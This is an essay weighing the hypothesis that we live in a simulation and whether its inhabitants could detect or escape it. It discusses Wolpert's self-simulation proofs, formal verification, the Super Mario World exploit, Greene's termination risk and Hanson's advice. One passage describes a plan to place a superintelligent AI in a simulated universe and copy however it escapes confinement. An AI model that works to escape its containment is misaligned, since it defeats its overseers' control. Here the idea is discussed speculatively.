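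David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, proves that a universe can simulate any universe whose changes a computer could in principle calculate, provided it contains a general-purpose computer whose memory can grow as much as necessary. If its own changes are calculable too, and the computer meets a slightly stricter condition, the universe can also simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. He proves this second result with a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can work with a complete description of itself.

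One of Wolpert's examples shows how the computer can avoid having to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. The computer starts with a full description of its surroundings at nine o'clock, is cut off from them, and does nothing but count until noon, so its own state at noon is easy to work out. After noon, it calculates what state the surroundings were in at noon. When it finishes, its memory holds a description of the entire universe at noon, including itself. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating and gives another version that follows the universe through a series of moments. But he proves that any self-simulation finishes later than the moment it describes. If the computer finished by noon, its memory at noon would have to contain a description of that same memory and of everything else too.

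Universes can therefore form loops, in which we simulate another civilization that is simulating us, and neither is above the other. So logic does not require each level to be weaker than the one that runs it. Wolpert's result assumes unlimited memory and as much time as the calculation takes, and he does not investigate whether our physics permits such a computer. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard asked how many people a limited amount of computing can support, and their upper limit still applies wherever computing is limited.

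Wolpert also points out a problem with calculating the probability of the hypothesis by treating all possible universes as equally likely. There are infinitely many universes of the kind he considers, and they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They cannot all have the same probability, because the total would then be either zero or infinity instead of 1. Bostrom's indifference principle avoids this problem because it applies to people in an actual population, but he agrees that an infinite population needs different treatment. For that case, he suggests measuring how common simulated people are within larger and larger regions around the computer that runs our simulation.

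### What is left of "probably"

Hotz told Fridman without qualification that we live in a simulation. On the evidence here, he could defend only the claim that we might. To defend "probably", he would need both fair confidence that civilizations like ours survive and go on to make ancestor simulations and a reason to reject Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's ceiling. Without either, the figure of 5 percent is more reasonable than the even odds an escape planner might prefer. If there is also an even chance that the simulation has an opening and an even chance that we could use it, the probability of escape is one in eighty at 5 percent, compared with one in eight at even odds.

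Hotz could restore the higher figure by adopting Bostrom's suggestion that simulators keep simulated civilizations from computing too much. But such simulators would be monitoring what we build and ready to intervene, so they would be much harder to escape.

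## Whether simulated people could get out, and whether they should try

Hotz allowed that if we live in a simulation, it might be a closed one, which people inside could neither exploit nor detect. In the part of his 2019 interview that circulates as the AI Podcast's *Are We Living in a Simulation?*, he compared such a simulation to a well-designed virtual machine, a computer imitated in software. A program issues the same instructions on a virtual machine as on a physical computer, but other software carries them out. If the imitation is perfect, the results are also the same, so nothing the program calculates can reveal the difference.

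Hotz and Fridman agreed that there is always some way to detect a real virtual machine. To do so, a programmer has to know how physical computers behave and look for differences, such as an operation that takes slightly too long. But we have never seen an unsimulated universe to compare ours with. Even if nothing limited the speed of light in base reality, we would have no reason to find our own limit suspicious.

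### What a proof could guarantee

The formal proof that Hotz imagined would start from a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. The programmers would then prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. If the specification barred simulated events from affecting the rest of the computer, and the proof was sound, a hacker inside the simulation would never find a bug that let her out.

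Fridman doubted that a language for such proofs could express anything as complicated as a universe. These languages generally accept only programs that are certain to finish, so they cannot express everything that a general-purpose, or Turing-complete, language can. Hotz replied that a simulation with a scheduled end does not need a Turing-complete language, and that entropy seems to give our universe an end. He added that the universe might have very simple basic rules even though it is very large. His reply answers Fridman's objection by showing that a proof is possible, but it does not show that anyone has written one.

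However, a proof could not close every channel. Simulators who want to learn anything from a simulation have to let some information out, if only to a screen, and Moravec's Cellticks used that route. A proof about a program also holds only if the hardware runs the program correctly. Hotz allowed for this by stipulating that nothing inside the simulation could push the hardware out of "spec", the range of conditions in which it works as designed.

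One experiment has looked for hardware faults like those that helped the Cellticks. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that compared memory errors in a computer at the Earth's surface and in a shielded bunker underground. If radiation in the simulators' world caused the errors, moving the computer within our world would not change the error rate. The rate fell significantly underground, so most of the errors came from radiation in our own world. Rarer faults from the simulators' world could still be hidden among them.

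Some of the plans Yampolskiy collects are meant to cause such faults on purpose. In one, taken from an April Fools' post, 100 million people meditate until the simulators' software packs them all onto one machine, then all become extremely active at once. In another, we build simulations that build simulations, until the outer computer runs out of memory. The hope is that an overloaded system will skip its safety checks. But it might only slow down, without anyone inside noticing, or crash and kill everyone inside.

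### Super Mario World

Yampolskiy's best example of characters' actions changing their own world comes from the video game Super Mario World. In 2016 a player known as SethBling put a version of Flappy Bird into an unmodified copy of the game by hand, in under an hour. He used a glitch in the handling of power-ups to make the console run his code, and entered the rest of the code by moving Mario to precise positions and spin-jumping. The next year he and Cooper Harasyn installed an editor for the console's memory, which let a player give Mario telekinesis.

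Yampolskiy infers that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could have done this from inside the game. He assumes Mario's own actions would write to the same memory as a player's button presses. But SethBling also connected extra controllers and held down several of their buttons, and Mario has no controllers to connect.

Mario would also lack the players' knowledge. The players could read the cartridge's code, watch the memory change, and restart after a crash, and SethBling relied on a setup that another player had discovered. Many of the required sequences fail if Mario is one pixel out of place, and a wrong move might freeze his world permanently. Yampolskiy prints one such sequence beside an ancient spell that involves the blood of a lion cub, and the two look similar. Someone inside the simulation who didn't know why the steps worked would have difficulty telling a real exploit from a superstition.

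Even complete success would have left Mario inside the console. Flappy Bird ran on the same machine, and the only change outside it was the picture on the television. The example therefore supports the hope of editing our world, perhaps to remove suffering, more than the hope of leaving it.

### The simulators hold the machine

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard consider people who try to hide from their simulators by moving into a simulated world of their own, which runs on an encrypted quantum computer. The simulators still hold the machine, so they can divert the information that makes up the fugitives' minds into a different circuit before the encryption takes effect, and put something else in its place. The fugitives are then in a world the simulators control, but believe they are safe. Angry simulators could instead make that world a hell, which would show the fugitives that they had been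 living in a simulation.

The same method should work on people trying to reach the simulators' world, since an escaping mind would also be data in the simulators' computer, though Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard do not apply it to this case. Keeping an escape plan secret would also be hard. The two argue that human thought depends on large-scale, redundant signals in the brain, which simulators could copy without disturbing the quantum states that might otherwise reveal the spying.

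Someone who escaped the simulation couldn't be sure of having reached base reality, because the new world might be a decoy or the simulators might be living in a simulation themselves. Yampolskiy concedes that people may be unable to tell a partial escape from a complete one. He suggests that someone who came back could convince sceptics by winning several lotteries in a row, but that would show only that the person could control events in our world.

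Somebody would have to notice an exploit to intercept it, though. Turchin and colleagues include in their catalogue abandoned simulations, which keep running after their creators lose interest, and expect these to have more glitches. An exploit would be most likely to work in one of these, but nobody who could help would be watching.

### What would survive outside

Futurism raised the question of how simulated beings would continue to exist outside the simulation. If we only send a message out, nobody needs to exist outside. If the simulators copy a person into a robot or another computer, then on Bostrom's view of the mind the copy could be conscious, but the original is still inside and will die if the simulation stops. Moving a person may be no better. Computers usually move a file to another machine by copying it and deleting the original, so someone who thinks a copy is a different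 person will think the move kills the original and replaces them.

Someone who thinks a copy is the same person has less reason to leave. Turchin and colleagues point out that if there are enough simulations, some will contain exact copies of us. If ten copies of a person exist and nine of their simulations end, one copy lives on, and whether that counts as survival depends on one's theory of personal identity. If a person can escape by being copied out of the simulation, she might also survive a shutdown through her copies elsewhere. The escaper's best reply is that a copy made on the way out would remember her whole life up to that moment, while copies elsewhere may already have begun to live differently.

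Some people might want to leave just because they think a simulated world is fake. Yampolskiy writes that anyone who wants to be effective should try to improve the real world, not the simulated one. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this contrast between real and simulated worlds. According to Preston Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Chalmers argues that a belief such as "I have hands" would remain true if the world turned out to consist of bits that somebody had programmed, and that we would have learned what hands are made of. On this view, someone who escapes moves from one real place to another and needs some other reason to prefer the destination.

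Hotz seems to agree, at least when it comes to housing. In the same conversation with Fridman, he said he would like to move into virtual reality because he could rent a much better apartment there. When Fridman warned that the neighbours would have nice apartments too, Hotz answered that this would not make his any less good. He judged the apartment by what it would be like to live in, and by the same standard, a good life in a simulation is a reason to stay there.

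### The risk of finding out

Greene argues that even testing whether we live in a simulation could be a mistake. He has in mind a test proposed by the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage, which would look for a pattern in the highest-energy cosmic rays. Such a pattern might appear if the simulators divide space into a grid, as human physicists do in their own simulations.

Greene compares the test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the test finds nothing, we learn very little, since a better simulation would hide its grid. If it succeeds, we may not live to benefit. Greene thinks that simulators may well be researchers who run many versions of history and compare them to answer questions such as what caused the First World War. If the inhabitants of one version discovered they were simulated and changed their behavior as a result, that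 version would no longer help answer such questions, and the easiest response would be to stop it. He allows for exceptions, such as a simulation designed to study that very discovery.

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the argument depends on. Say there is a 1 in 20 chance that we live in a simulation, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test would then reveal it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the simulators would respond by ending our world. Let the discovery be worth 1,000 units if we survive it, and let the end of the world cost 1,000,000. The expected value of making the discovery is then

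0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000,000 = −99,100.

The chance of a discovery is only 1 in 20,000, so the test is worth about −5 units. A lower probability that we are in a simulation makes this loss smaller but cannot turn it into a gain. The test would be worth running only if the chance that a discovery leads to termination were below about 1 in 1,000, or if the test were useful for some other reason. If measuring cosmic rays teaches physicists something worth 10 units whatever they find, the total rises to about +5.

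Greene would probably still object to the test, even though in this example it has a 1 in 200,000 chance of destroying the world. He says that if physicists had found even a 1 in 100,000 chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, only extreme rewards could have justified going ahead. Hotz's project offers a larger reward than knowledge, but the possible loss is the same.

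Greene also made his case in The New York Times, and the blogger Scott Alexander answered it in *Don't Fear The Simulators* on Slate Star Codex. Alexander argues that simulators can react to our discovery only if they are monitoring us, and that beings able to monitor a whole world could presumably read about the test in the newspaper. They would know about it years ahead and could fake the result. They would also have run many other simulations whose inhabitants thought of the same test, and would have fixed the problem by now.

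Greene notes that programmers often find it simpler and safer to stop a faulty program than to have it modify itself, and that large changes could make a simulation useless for research. But a faked reading is a small change, and it would make the simulation more accurate, because the same experiment in base reality would find nothing. Alexander's reply is therefore convincing about tests, but it does not help Hotz, because simulators who can fake a cosmic-ray measurement can also fake an exploit that appears to work.

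Alexander takes more seriously the danger that we might use too much computing power, perhaps by running simulations of our own. One escape plan in Yampolskiy's collection would do this by building a simulated replica of our universe, putting a superintelligent AI in it, and copying whatever method the AI uses to get out. Greene analyses a simpler case, in which a computer scientist named Margaret has written a program that will simulate her past life millions of times and terminate any simulated Margaret who decides to run the program herself. If Margaret decides to run it, she should expect that the original Margaret, who had the same reasons, did so too. She is then almost certainly one of the copies and about to die. If she refuses for reasons the original would share, there are probably no copies, and she is probably the original.

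Greene concludes that Margaret should not run the program, although decision theorists disagree about how to justify this. Evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence about her situation and clearly implies that she should refrain. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice matter, and some of its defenders think it gives no stable answer here, because running the program looks safer the surer she is that she won't. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) rejects the common assumption that running simulations ourselves must raise the odds that we are in one. If he is right, the replica plan is weaker evidence about our situation than Margaret's choice is about hers, but it could still overload the computer.

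### Guessing what the simulators want

Whether trying to escape is dangerous depends on why the simulation exists. Yampolskiy, one of Turchin's co-authors, expects a simulation built to imprison dangerous minds to have good security and one built for entertainment to have very little. He also considers the possibility that we are in an escape game whose makers want us to find the way out.

Turchin and colleagues rank overloaded computers first among the likely causes of a simulation's termination, and the inhabitants' awareness that they are simulated only fifth. They think philosophical speculation probably does no harm, and that if people saw an undeniable glitch, the simulators could rewind and correct it. If we live in a simulation, its survival through some twenty years of public discussion is only mildly reassuring, because nobody is left to report from simulations that ended.

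They think that most of the more likely kinds of simulation will end within a few hundred years, for instance soon after their inhabitants create a powerful AI. That would strengthen the case for escape, since people whose world will soon end have less to lose by trying. But they also describe simulations built to resurrect the dead, whose inhabitants all move on to an afterlife and would be taking a pointless risk by trying to escape. We cannot tell which kind we are in, so we don't know whether an escape attempt would be our only hope or a serious mistake.

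*How To Live In A Simulation*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2001), tries to draw practical advice from this kind of guesswork. He argues that we should weigh our decisions across all the worlds we might be in, so even a modest chance of being simulated should affect them. He imagines a simulated party that lasts one night, run for a single guest from the future. A simulated partygoer has no reason to save for retirement, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because Ethiopia doesn't exist in her world. More generally, Hanson advises people to live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy.

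Hanson's advice about escape is ambiguous. Simulations may end when too many of their inhabitants become confident that they are in one, which is a reason not to found Hotz's church. But if many people in the simulators' own past talked this way, having too few do so might also be a problem. A jailbreak would also be entertaining, which is a reason to try one. In *Re*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (2001) quotes Hal Finney's complaint that an early version of the advice contained 21 "if"s and that such speculation depends too much on the simulators' desires. Bostrom was blunter, telling New Scientist (2002) that anyone who began changing their life over this would be "a mad loony".

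In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks people who raise the simulation hypothesis whether he could ever hope to find evidence about it. If they say yes, he wants to hear the evidence. If they say no, he ranks it number 4,385 on his list of worries. He doubts that we should live differently if the world runs in Python than if God is dreaming it, an idea theologians discussed long before digital computers existed. Chalmers replied that the question has an answer even if we can never find it, because the simulators could truthfully say that we are in a simulation. Aaronson would only call the question "pre-meaningful" until somebody showed him why it matters.

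Chalmers may be right that the hypothesis is meaningful, but that would not tell anyone what to do. Turchin and colleagues observe that even a flawless simulation could end at any moment, or the simulators could reveal themselves, so the hypothesis may have consequences for us. But we cannot tell which of our actions would make those consequences better or worse unless we know the simulators' motives. Hotz's closed simulation is the extreme case, because people inside could neither detect it nor escape.

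### The rhetorical reading

None of this refutes Hotz if he only wanted to change how people see their lives. Telling a story about escape doesn't require finding an exploit or surviving the journey out. It should also be safe. Greene distinguishes philosophical theorizing from experiments because people in base reality would theorize in the same way, so theorizing wouldn't harm the simulators' research.

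The drawback is that the argument no longer depends on our living in a simulation. Aaronson's point about theology then applies, because preachers have long told their listeners to look up from worldly affairs.

Hanson's essay also supports the worry that the story could backfire. He started from the same possibility as Hotz, reasoned about it carefully, and concluded that people should think less about the future and one another. Hotz's version therefore works best on listeners who take the simulation seriously enough to be moved by it but don't ask what it would imply.
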